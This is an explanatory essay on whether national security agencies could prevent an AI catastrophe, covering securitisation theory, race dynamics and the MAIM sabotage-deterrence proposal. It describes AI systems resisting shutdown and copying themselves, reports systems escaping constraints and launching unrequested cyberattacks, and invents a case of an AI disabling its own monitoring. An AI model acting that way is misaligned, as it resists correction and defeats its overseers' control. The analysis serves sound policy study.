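# Whether the security agencies of the major powers could prevent an AI catastrophe

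## The argument that security agencies will step in, and what it assumes

Governments increasingly treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable systems, known as frontier AI. Several of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual work a person can, and then superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all such work. Many researchers think this could end very badly. In a survey of nearly 3,000 researchers who had published on machine learning, cited by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, between 38% and 51% gave at least a one-in-ten chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Some people who take such numbers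 seriously are still fairly calm, because they expect the intelligence services, armed forces and security ministries of the largest states to step in before the worst happens.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as Eastern Eye reported in *Trump's AI power move*. An American official who uses the phrase may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot.

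### The argument in premises

The reasoning behind the hope is short:

1. Advanced AI threatens the survival of states.
2. Protecting the survival of the state is the job of its security agencies.
3. These agencies have money, secrecy, legal powers and armed force that companies, civil regulators and universities lack.
4. So they will act before AI causes a catastrophe.

According to the first three steps, the agencies have a reason to act and the tools to do so. Those steps don't establish when the agencies will act or for what purpose, and most of the argument's difficulties concern these two questions.

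Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher turned AI investor, wrote the best-known case for expecting government involvement in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). In the chapter *IV. The Project* he finds it absurd to think that the US government would leave superintelligence to a start-up, and he forecasts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The companies might work under contract, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do for the Pentagon, or merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the state, so the project need not involve formal nationalisation. He expects growing agreement among scientists and officials to trigger it, helped along by a frightening demonstration, such as AI that helps novices make bioweapons, or by the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI companies.

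Aschenbrenner's evidence is mostly analogy. In late February 2020, he recalls, almost nobody in the United States took Covid-19 seriously, and within weeks the whole country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He also cites the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein's letter reached the President in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full-scale effort started only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner concedes that the response to AI will also be late and clumsy. The United States could survive a late response to Covid, but the dispute is over whether it could survive a late response to superintelligence. The atomic bomb is also an awkward precedent for preventing a catastrophe, because the state stepped in to build the dangerous technology.

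In Aschenbrenner's account, the government project aims to beat the authoritarian powers to superintelligence, then use its lead to solve safety problems, impose a nonproliferation regime on everyone else and shut down rogue systems that others had built carelessly. He predicts the project but doesn't promise that it will go well. The essay therefore makes a fair case that the agencies will get involved and a much weaker one that they will prevent a catastrophe. Elsewhere in the series, according to the Axios summary *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he warns that no "crack team" is coming and that perhaps a few hundred people understand what is about to happen.

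### Which agencies

In the United States, the relevant bodies are the Defense Department, the FBI, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, and the intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the intelligence agencies and since October 2026 has also headed a White House AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). China has the Ministry of State Security, the Ministry of Public Security and the People's Liberation Army, which all answer to the Communist Party leadership. Britain has MI5, MI6, the signals agency GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, and an AI Security Institute that tests models and is part of a civilian department. Russia has the FSB for domestic security, the SVR for foreign intelligence and the GRU for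 military intelligence.

The United States and China each have leading AI companies that are subject to their own police and courts. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it. Russia has no comparable company to restrain, so its services matter more because they might steal or sabotage other countries' work.

### Three kinds of catastrophe

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, distinguishes several dangers that are easy to confuse. Three of them matter most here.

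Misuse means people using AI to do enormous harm, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking infrastructure. In a small demonstration of this risk, researchers took an AI system designed to find medicines and had it propose thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes in ways the operators cannot stop. Bengio explains how this might happen without anyone intending it. An AI agent is more likely to achieve almost any long-term goal if it keeps running, so self-preservation can emerge as a by-product of whatever its makers asked for. A sufficiently capable agent might then copy itself across the internet, persuade or threaten people, and reduce its dependence on them.

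The last danger is war between great powers over AI. One state might attack because it fears what a rival is about to gain, even if the rival's AI would have worked as planned.

Security agencies know two of these dangers well. Misuse resembles terrorism and weapons proliferation, and war is what armies prepare for. Loss of control fits poorly with how they usually think about threats. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls it a "blind spot" in security doctrine, because defence planners think about hostile states and people, and a self-directed AI system might be impossible to deter or threaten. The paper is some evidence that the blind spot is not total, since three people at a weapons laboratory wrote it.

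Reducing one of the three dangers can also increase the others. The MIRI agenda rates a US government project to build advanced AI as low in misuse risk, because fewer people would have access to the technology, but high in the risks of both war and loss of control. These ratings are unmeasured judgements by a team that wants an international halt. Bengio, who does not share all of MIRI's views, makes much the same point, warning that dealing with one threat while neglecting the others could be a monumental mistake.

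### Will there be moments to intervene?

A more general form of this hope does not depend on security agencies in particular. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to stories in which humanity fails to respond as dangerous AI approaches, and predicts substantial regulation by default. The chief executive of Google has gone further and suggested that humanity becomes more likely to rally against the risk as it rises. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him and answers that technologists and politicians each expect the other group to solve the problem.

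Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn the general hope into a proper argument, which they name "checkpoints for intervention". Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the energy and chips it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it get at weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. Each of these is a checkpoint, and at each one people have a chance to intervene. So people can prevent the catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is that if a doomsday computer worries us, we should not build one. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice and turn the computers off. (He later changed his mind about the danger, though it was misuse that came to worry him.)

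Swoboda and colleagues reply by separating the checkpoints before superintelligence exists from those after, which they think are close to worthless. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack into military networks without waiting for anyone to grant it access, copy itself, and embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that switching it off would wreck the society that relies on them. Much of this follows from defining superintelligence as better than people at everything, which includes escaping shutdown. The reply has less force for weaker systems, which might misbehave visibly while people can still catch them.

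The earlier checkpoint, deciding not to build a dangerous AI, looks better but needs two further conditions: people must recognise that what they are about to build is dangerous, and they must cooperate to stop everyone from building it. The danger may be hard to recognise, because new abilities have appeared in AI models without warning and developers understand little of how their models work inside. Cooperation has also been hard to get. When an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause in AI development, no leading company joined. Security agencies could help here, because a company cannot ignore a court order or armed officers at a data centre as easily as it can ignore an open letter. A determined state could therefore make the firms on its own soil cooperate. It would still have to deal with rival states, and its coercive power would not help officials recognise a dangerous model.

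The newest form of the reply is that the checkpoints themselves may close without anyone noticing. In *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, Barnett (2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He judges five almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. The four he considers reversible are mostly political, such as company lobbying or a refusal to accept inspectors. If he is right, a late change of policy in Washington or Beijing could remove the political obstacles and still come too late to control the technology. He adds that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. The classification is one researcher's judgement, but the uncertainty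 he describes is hard to dispute.

### What the agencies could do

Talk of governments "stepping in" covers actions as different as reading a company's test results and bombing a data centre.

| Action | What it would involve | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Collecting information on AI companies, chips and foreign projects | All three |
| Testing | Examining models for dangerous abilities, ideally before release | Misuse, loss of control |
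| Legal orders | Blocking a product, an export or a training run | Misuse, loss of control |
| Takeover of a project | Bringing private AI development under state direction | Misuse, theft by rivals |
| Sabotage of a rival | Disabling a foreign project by covert, cyber or physical means | A rival's dominance, loss of control abroad |
| Checking an agreement | Verifying that other states keep to agreed limits | War, loss of control |
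| Emergency response | Containing an AI system or an attack already under way | Misuse, loss of control |

Detailed proposals exist for the milder actions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends that the US government set up confidential information-sharing with AI companies, a team of officials to assess models, and incident plans for specific scenarios. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) is relevant to legal orders. It considers how a state that is home to frontier companies might withdraw their products from countries that depend on them, for example through export controls. Takeover has had some official support since 2024, when a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) discusses that proposal, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI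 Project* (2025) sets out the safeguards such a project would need.

The harsher actions have advocates too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt, an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Bengio wrote in 2024 that there was not yet a reliable way to verify an AI treaty. Barnett takes some comfort from the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He also cites a study by RAND, an American research institute, that explored extreme emergency measures to stop a rogue AI, including electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions and a shutdown of the global internet. He doubts that even those would be enough, since some data centres have shielding.

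### Seven assumptions

For the hope to come true, several separate things have to go right. Each has a short name here.

1. *Notice*: agencies realise in time that AI has become dangerous. Aschenbrenner forecasts in *Lock Down the Labs* that AI will become the top priority of every intelligence agency in the world, though the agencies he has in mind there are busy stealing it.
2. *Right threat*: agencies see the danger to everyone, and not only the danger of losing a race. Officials who fear only the second have a reason to speed AI up.
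3. *Detection*: agencies can find dangerous projects, including hidden ones abroad. Most AI computing power currently sits in a few large data centres, which helps. Barnett points out that the number of chips elsewhere is growing fast.
4. *Means*: agencies can stop what they find. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, whereas running the finished model takes only a few, so a project is far easier to stop before it succeeds. Afterwards there may be copies, and nobody yet knows how to prove that every copy is gone.
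5. *Restraint*: agencies stop the technology and do not seize it for themselves. The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks that governments are bound to bring AI under national security control, and warns in *Locked Down* against trusting that process blindly. The MIRI agenda lists a stable global dictatorship among the catastrophes to avoid, and an agency that captured a superintelligence would be well placed to bring one about.
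6. *Escalation*: action against a dangerous project does not start a war. This matters most for sabotage, and for any attempt to enforce limits on a nuclear-armed state.
7. *Time*: the interval between a recognisable danger and a catastrophe is long enough for action to work. An agency can notice at once and still fail here, if AI systems speed up AI research and the interval shrinks to weeks.

If each assumption had an 80% chance of holding, and they were independent, all seven would hold together only about 21% of the time. The 80% figure is invented, and independence is unrealistic, since a government that takes the danger seriously will probably also spend more on finding chips. Some actions also don't need all seven assumptions to hold. For example, police who arrest a small group trying to make a pathogen are unlikely to set off a war. Still, confidence that governments will notice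 the danger goes only a small way towards showing that they could prevent a catastrophe. Meeting one assumption can also make another harder to meet. Officials who wait longer for proof can be surer of what they are facing, but they have less time left to act.

### Why the question is practical in late 2026

Agencies already have to make some of these choices. By May 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), leading systems could write and debug software, analyse scientific material and help users plan multi-step operations, though unevenly. In July, autonomous systems built by OpenAI escaped their constraints and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. Companies are also trying to automate AI research itself, which could give governments less warning. Experts disagree about what these developments mean. The report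 describes one camp that considers AI overhyped, another that sees a powerful but manageable technology like electricity, and a third that expects systems beyond human control. It advises policymakers to ask whether evidence that would settle the disagreement is likely to arrive in time for them to change course.

No security agency has yet confronted a superintelligence, so all the evidence on the seven assumptions is indirect. Political theory can explain how governments come to treat something as a threat, but not which threat they will choose. Game theorists can work out what rational states would do, though they have to assume the payoffs. Engineers and intelligence specialists can estimate whether satellites, informants or chip tracking would expose a secret project, but not whether any leader would act on the discovery. Historical cases involve real decisions under real danger, but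 mostly about technologies that moved more slowly and could not copy themselves. In crisis exercises, experts and former officials respond to an imagined AI emergency and face no consequences for their mistakes. The record of 2025 and 2026 shows how agencies have dealt with actual AI systems, but it covers a short period and systems well below superintelligence.

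## Whether security agencies will see the right danger

Governments do not rank dangers by how many people they kill. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 critique of *Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a hypothetical example in which one country builds a coal plant beside its border and the smoke kills ten of the neighbour's citizens every year. Hardly anyone would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant. If the first country instead fires a missile that kills five people, bombing the launch site becomes a real possibility. Whether agencies notice that AI is dangerous, and whether they identify the right threat, therefore depends partly on how people in power classify dangers.

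### How an issue becomes a security threat

International relations scholars call this process securitisation. A group of researchers known as the Copenhagen School gave the theory its best-known form in the late 1980s. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* sets out its main parts, which fit together roughly like this:

1. Someone with authority declares that something threatens survival. For AI, this could be a national security adviser or the head of an AI company.
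2. The declaration identifies both a threat and something that needs protection. "China may build superintelligence first" makes China the threat and the nation the thing to protect. "Nobody may be able to control superintelligence" makes the technology the threat, and everyone needs protection from it.
3. An audience accepts the claim. Until then the speaker has only made an attempt, which scholars call a securitising move.
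4. The authorities can then take measures that ordinary politics would have blocked, such as secrecy, emergency spending, detention without trial or war.

These steps do not require the threat to be real. The review's first example is George W. Bush, who persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had usable weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion of Iraq, inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons.

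The audience doesn't have to be the general public either. Tony Blair failed to win over British public opinion before the Iraq war, but he needed only Parliament's approval, and Parliament voted for the war. Some scholars call the body whose approval is needed the "enabling audience". For many American decisions on AI, the enabling audience could be a president and a few advisers, who can classify information or restrict an export without asking Congress. A government that works this way can respond quickly, but its response depends heavily on what those few people understand about AI.

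According to *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), officials find it easier to securitise technology that their audience has never used. People who work with a chatbot every day can compare a frightening story about it with their own experience, but they can't do that with a secret military system or a superintelligence that nobody has built. This should help officials who want to warn about a Chinese breakthrough as much as those who want to warn about loss of control.

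Securitisation theory explains past decisions better than it predicts new ones. Its founders said little about how to tell when an audience has accepted that something is a threat. One later researcher suggested looking for a change in policy, but policies change by degrees, so it's unclear how much change should count. The theory can therefore show that governments might seize on the wrong AI danger, but not how likely they are to do so.

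### When humanity is the thing to protect

In macrosecuritisation, the thing that needs protection is larger than a state, and in the most ambitious cases it is all of humanity. Nathan Sears, a political scientist, wrote his doctoral thesis on why attempts at macrosecuritisation so often fail. He defended it at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023) and died five months later, before he could turn it into a book.

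Sears used "failure" to mean that states do too little to reduce or neutralise a danger after someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue has presented it as a threat to humanity's existence and proposed extraordinary action. His explanation, in the thesis abstract on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, is that no world authority can act on humanity's behalf, so the decision falls to the great powers. (In a separate paper he defined a great power as a state able to destroy humanity, and counted three: the United States, Russia and China.) Inside these states, he argued, people who want to protect humanity compete with people who want to protect the nation. When the second group wins, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the common danger, and the great powers don't reach agreement.

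He thought three conditions influence which group wins:

- how stable the distribution of power between states is;
- how much influence each group at home has over the officials it needs to convince, and what its interests are;
- what political leaders personally believe about the threat.

The first condition looks unfavorable in the case of AI, since both Washington and Beijing think AI could change which of them is stronger. The second is mixed, because AI companies have far more money and access than the scientists who warn about AI, though some company leaders give the same warnings. The third is the easiest to change quickly, and much of the hope for a good response depends on it.

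Sears compared ten attempts. According to the summaries in *Against Aschenbrenner* and *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), the four on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole succeeded at least in part. The six that failed concerned international control of atomic energy (the subject of the 1946 Baruch Plan), a ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the later "climate emergency", biodiversity loss, and AI. The thesis examined three cases in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards.

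Four of the ten cases were partial successes, which is a better record than one might expect from a theory of failure. That doesn't imply a 40% chance of partial success with AI, because the ten cases overlap heavily, with nuclear weapons appearing in four forms and climate change in two. Sears also had to classify AI as a failure while the case was still going on, and he finished the thesis a month before ChatGPT was released.

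Other scholars would classify some cases differently. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, because the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, go further, saying that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has yet succeeded. They find the existing explanations for these failures unconvincing and ad hoc, and look for a better one in how people think about time, since calling a threat existential implies that humanity's time may run out.

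Belfield also objects, more hopefully, that Sears should have considered the limits on anti-ballistic missiles, a case in which great powers did cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted those limits in 1972 largely because each thought they would improve its own security. If that is right, states can restrain a dangerous technology without first agreeing to put humanity ahead of the nation.

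### What people expect the state to do about AI

Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AGI project is mainly about a national race. He wants America to lead and AI companies to be protected as tightly as the B-21 bomber, a secret military aircraft. He worries most that China or another adversary will steal an AI system able to do AI research just as progress is about to accelerate.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made an AGI "Manhattan Project" its top recommendation. It called for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, wording that Katzke and Futerman (2025) quote in order to criticise it in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. Gladstone AI, an American firm that has advised the US government on AI risks, examined in *America's Superintelligence Project* what it would take to secure and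 oversee such an effort. Because the Commission's job is to study competition with China, it will tend to see AI as part of that competition. Its recommendation is therefore weak evidence about which danger is greater, though better evidence of what advice officials will hear.

In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), a talk to technologists and policymakers, former Pentagon official Mark Beall distinguished a race against China for economic and military supremacy from humanity's race against time to learn to control the AI it is building. He warned that confusing the two would invite catastrophe.

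His programme shows how hard they are to separate in practice. He wanted tighter export controls, faster adoption of AI by the armed forces and a Defense Department "twice as lethal at half the cost". He also wanted an AGI treaty with China and alignment research (work on making AI do what its makers intend) funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He would consider nationalising AI development if the constitutional order were at risk. Much of what he wanted on exports and defence would give China reasons to hurry. Even so, Beall is evidence that someone can spend years in the Pentagon, distrust Beijing deeply and still conclude that nobody can win a race to AGI.

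Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of RAND are less concerned with what officials believe beforehand. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), they observe that security leaders seldom choose their priorities. The September 11 attacks upset George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's foreign commitments, revolutions in Arab countries drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. This supports the *notice* assumption, since a large enough AI incident would probably get attention whatever the government had planned. But they add that in each case policymakers had seen many of the underlying forces and still failed to plan for the worst results. An event can also get attention without settling what the attention should be on, as when the United States invaded Iraq eighteen months after September 11.

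Anton Leicht has changed his mind about whether the security state will take charge. In March 2025, he wrote in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that this was far from certain. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget. When President Trump presented Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits. Private investors were already paying for rapid progress, and the President's supporters in the technology industry wanted the government to stay out.

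Leicht also noticed that several groups gained from predicting securitisation. Leading AI companies could use a close relationship with the government to keep out competitors, defence contractors could win business, and safety advocates could get a hearing from Republicans who disliked ordinary regulation. He feared that if enough people prepared for securitisation, they would bring it about.

By the summer of 2026, after AI systems had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for, Leicht expected the government to respond. That is a large change in little over a year, and it makes agencies seem unlikely to miss the danger completely. But he expected different parts of the government to respond to separate problems, such as misuse, the theft of models, and distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. The Treasury Secretary, for example, became involved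 because small banks were worried about cybersecurity. These problems all involve hostile people, so an agency could deal with every one of them and still pay little attention to AI that escapes its own operators.

### Whether a security framing favours speed

The main objection to relying on security agencies is that they will see the danger as losing a race, and will respond by going faster. *Against Aschenbrenner* supports this by counting words in Aschenbrenner's series, which mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of the series' seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger AGI poses to humanity, while three refer to an existential race with China. Word counts are a crude measure, though, and Aschenbrenner writes at length about the difficulty of controlling AI.

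The more important argument is that once leaders believe national survival depends on being first, safety testing looks like a delay the country can't risk, and promises to slow down later become hard to keep. There may be a race even if the supposed rival isn't trying to win one.

American politics offers some support for this. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned of foreign adversaries turning AI into a weapon. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) connects such warnings to the argument that the United States can't afford to regulate AI. Companies have made a similar case for themselves. When the government asked for advice on its AI plan, Amazon replied that policies favouring technological dynamism and open markets best served national security.

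*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 25 statements by government agencies, scientific organisations and the media, found two main ways of talking about AI, either naming adversaries and justifying extraordinary measures or treating AI as a risk for ordinary preventive regulation. Politicians can therefore choose between them, though 25 statements can't show which is more influential.

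Not every security measure has sped up AI. Leicht writes that by the summer of 2026, American officials had delayed or restricted the release of several leading models. These measures limited who could use a finished model, which helps against misuse and theft, but they did not stop a company from training a stronger model and using it internally, where some of the worst loss-of-control scenarios begin.

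Aschenbrenner argues that racing need not sacrifice safety, because a lead is what makes safety possible. A country one or two years ahead could pause for six months during the most dangerous period to work on controlling its systems, but a country only one or two months ahead could not. This plan requires that researchers can solve the problem in the time available, that the government knows when to pause, and that it is willing to use its lead for safety after years of treating that lead as essential to survival. The last condition seems the hardest to meet, because a rival could use the same months to catch up.

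*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, starts from two assumptions that would make a race to superintelligence attractive: the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and states are rational actors that want to survive. The paper argues that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous for three reasons.

- Rivals face domination if they lose, so they have a strong motive to attack before the leader succeeds.
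- The leader may lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat every other state.
- The people who do control such a system could also overpower their own country's courts, legislature and voters.

A state that wants to survive should therefore prefer an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence, provided it can check whether others comply. This argument against racing doesn't depend on concern for foreigners or future generations. Lewis-Jones (2025) makes a similar point about nuclear weapons in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, arguing that a national security policy that ends in the collapse of civilisation fails at its main purpose. *Against Aschenbrenner* is also compatible with this argument, since it predicts acceleration unless people see AGI itself as the threat.

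Most of the disagreement concerns what leaders believe about loss of control. Leaders have a reason to race if they think the winner will command a superintelligence, but nothing to gain from winning if they think it will escape whoever builds it. Some people, such as Aschenbrenner, believe the danger is real but expect researchers to overcome it with enough of a lead. For officials to show restraint, they would therefore have to believe both that AI could escape control and that their own side is unlikely to solve the problem in time.

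Even then, a leader might race if he expects the rival to build the system anyway and trusts his own engineers slightly more. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would be separate from the wider economy, conditions under which inspections have worked in the past. This is the weakest step in their case because, as Leicht pointed out in 2025, the most promising route to advanced AI runs through useful commercial products. The companies trying to build superintelligence also sell their current models to businesses, and they use much the same chips for both.

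### What happens to the powers afterwards

A state that sees the right danger could still fail the *restraint* assumption. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, says critics associate securitisation with a stronger executive, suspended individual rights, secrecy and state violence. Leicht adds that secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct, because officials can tell outside experts that those experts don't know what the secret systems can do. He also thinks securitisation is close to irreversible, since agencies rarely give up budgets and companies rarely give up protected contracts.

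Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitution to cope. Dubach quotes him in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* as saying that its checks and balances have held for more than 200 years through "crazy technological revolutions". But those checks depend partly on officials needing other people to carry out their orders, and a superintelligence could replace many of those people.

Asking security agencies to protect humanity wouldn't remove this problem, because an agency with emergency powers to save everyone has at least as much room to abuse them as one that claims only to defend a single country. In *Existential security*, a response to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether his approach would safeguard humanity or globalize power.

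### One intelligence report, two sets of orders

In an invented example, an American intelligence agency learns that a Chinese company has an AI system that now does most of the company's AI research. The system improved as much in the past three months as in the previous year. It has twice switched off software that was monitoring it, and the engineers don't know why. Officials could interpret this intelligence in two ways, and much depends on which they choose.

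| | A lost lead | A shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Main conclusion | China is several months ahead | A system that its makers may not control is improving quickly |
| What needs protection | The United States | Everyone, Americans included |
| The monitoring failures | A minor detail, or a delay that might help America | The most important part of the report |
| Orders to American companies | Train faster, with government help on chips and power, and postpone some tests | Look for the same behaviour at home and suspend similar training runs |
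| Orders to intelligence agencies | Steal the model and prepare to sabotage the project | Find out whether the engineers can still shut the system down |
| Message to Beijing | None | A warning, and an offer to pause together with inspections |

Under either interpretation, officials would want to protect American models from theft and learn more about the Chinese project. But if the monitoring failures came from an ordinary software fault and the engineers remain in full control, a warning to Beijing would reveal what the agency knows and achieve little.

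The report alone might not settle the matter, so the outcome could depend on what officials originally asked. Analysts assigned to measure China's lead will put the three months of progress on the first page, while those assigned to look for signs of lost control will start with the monitoring failures.

The first set of orders is also easier to begin, because Washington can carry it out without anyone else's agreement. A joint pause requires Beijing to respond, believe the warning and accept inspectors. If a president's advisers were evenly divided, he might approve the first set of orders while they prepared the diplomatic offer. If Beijing then discovered that American companies were training faster and American spies were preparing sabotage, it would have good reason to treat the offer as a trick.

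## Deterrence theory and the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. A government would normally see foreign preparations to sabotage its AI companies as proof of hostility, but they think such preparations could help to keep the peace, as long as each leading state makes them and knows that the others have too. They call the plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being attacked in return.

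Unlike the cooperation that Sears studied, MAIM doesn't require leaders to put humanity ahead of the nation. A leader who cares only about his own country would still want to stop a foreign superintelligence project, which makes the *right threat* assumption easier to meet, at least for AI that another country is building. But the case for MAIM is based on what governments would want if they understood their position, and there is no record yet of governments behaving this way.

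### Why a rival would want to stop the project

If the United States were close to superintelligence and China were well behind, Chinese leaders would have a reason to disable the American project whether or not the Americans could control the system. If the Americans kept control, they could use the system to design new weapons, perhaps including some that disable China's nuclear forces, and China would then depend on American goodwill. If they lost control, the system would endanger everyone, including China. Chinese leaders would therefore not need to predict the outcome, which even the American engineers might be unable to do.

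American promises would do little to reassure rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, point out that Russia would take no comfort from a pledge to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Oscar Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, offers one candidate for a pledge that would still bind the United States once it could defeat anyone. The AI would be designed to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same safeguard. Delaney suspects Washington would be reluctant to accept such a tight constraint.

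Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people directing them. Today's AI-assisted research doesn't count. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close, and human oversight would be weakest while it ran. A rival would therefore fear both falling permanently behind and the developer losing control of its AI. Even America's allies would have reason to worry about the loss of control.

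Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that superintelligence would let one country dominate the others. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States and progress was fairly steady. China could probably steal an American model, and nuclear powers could harden their forces against AI-enabled attack. Delaney adds in his later review that a state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks completely, and that even an ingenious attempt to disable an arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

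Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can't stake their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. That is enough for their purpose, because MAIM depends on what rival leaders fear, whether or not the fear is justified. But the leaders do have to be afraid, and according to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If those doubts are mistaken, the *notice* assumption could fail for China even if its spies are excellent.

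### From espionage to open attack

A state that decided to act would have a range of options, which form a ladder of escalation:

1. It spies on the rival's project to learn how far the work has got.
2. It sabotages the project covertly, for example by quietly degrading the process that trains a model.
3. It launches cyberattacks on data centres and makes little effort to hide them.
4. It destroys data centres or their power supply by physical force.
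5. It widens the conflict to threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

Delaney's list includes assassinating researchers and, at the extreme, detonating nuclear weapons high above the United States to burn out electronics across the country. He expects China to be much less willing to use the severe measures than the mild ones.

Escalating in this order gives the target several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure works before trying a harsher one. Hendrycks and Khoja think the options are realistic because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Most companies have poor security, and a powerful state could also block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

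They think these facts, left alone, would produce chaos, with frightened states attacking without warning. MAIM's proposals are meant to make the situation more orderly. States would tell one another which activities they consider intolerable and how they might respond, then refine those statements in talks. They would aim their threats at especially dangerous methods, such as a recursion. They would avoid fortifying their data centres in ways that a rival could read as preparation for a breakout. Over time they would add inspections and ways to check where chips are, so that nobody had to rely on spies alone. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should also want data centres in remote places, away from military bases and civilian infrastructure, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

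The advice against fortification makes it harder to prevent theft. MIRI's research agenda on avoiding extinction describes a possible future called "Threat of Sabotage", and notes that security would have to be good enough to stop theft yet poor enough to allow sabotage. An intruder who can reach a model to corrupt it can often copy it as well. Companies that leave themselves open to saboteurs may let thieves spread dangerous models to people who misuse them, but shutting the thieves out also rules out the milder kinds of sabotage and may leave a worried rival with only missiles. Delaney lists a refusal to pursue level 5 cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might favour, partly because it would make physical strikes less likely. Aschenbrenner recommends nearly the opposite, and wants the laboratories locked down.

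### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and look for each of them in MAIM.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | A contest over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A missile launch is unmistakable | Progress comes in small steps |
| Warning | The victim sees the missiles coming | Projects may be hidden, or visible but hard to judge |
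| Culprit | The victim knows who fired | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Survival | Enough weapons survive a first strike to hit back | Nobody knows what would survive an AI-enabled attack |
| Success | The response almost certainly gets through | The target can rebuild or move its work elsewhere |
| Control | Warheads do nothing until someone launches them | AI might escape its owners |
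| Shared understanding | Both sides know all of this | Few governments think in these terms yet |

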